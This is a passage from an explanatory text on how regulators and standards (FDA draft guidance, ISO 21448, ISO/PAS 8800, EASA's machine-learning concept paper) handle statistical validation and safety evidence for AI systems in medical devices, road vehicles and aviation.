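In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that goes into more detail about statistics. The guidance is not binding, but it recommends that manufacturers test on data that are independent of the development data and represent the intended patients. It also recommends that they report performance with confidence intervals, overall and for relevant subgroups. These intervals can be wide for a small subgroup, such as the 30 warts in the earlier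 example. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers explain how they established the true diagnoses, and encourages them to plan how they will monitor performance after a device is on sale.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers road vehicle hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera system misreading a sign. The developer decides how much remaining risk is acceptable and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of hours of driving without a dangerous error. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that such errors occur at most once per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without one. Developers following the standard also search for dangerous situations they don't yet know about, because an error rate measured only in familiar conditions would leave these out.

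ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements specific to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO issues to meet an urgent need before there is agreement on a full international standard. The specification covers errors caused by the model's limited performance as well as by faults, and it requires a safety argument connecting the requirements for the whole vehicle with those for the model and its data. A per-image error rate is only one part of that argument, because the developer also has to show how errors in single images affect the vehicle.

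The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that applicants should define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and give quantifiable limits on how much performance may drop on new data. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for public comment, as a step towards formal rules.

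The concept paper covers only systems that assist people or work with them. If a classifier's errors could by themselves cause a crash, the usual limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would apply, and Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing falls far short of demonstrating a rate that low. The designer would have to rely on other parts of the aircraft, or on the crew, to catch the classifier's errors, and would need evidence that they do.
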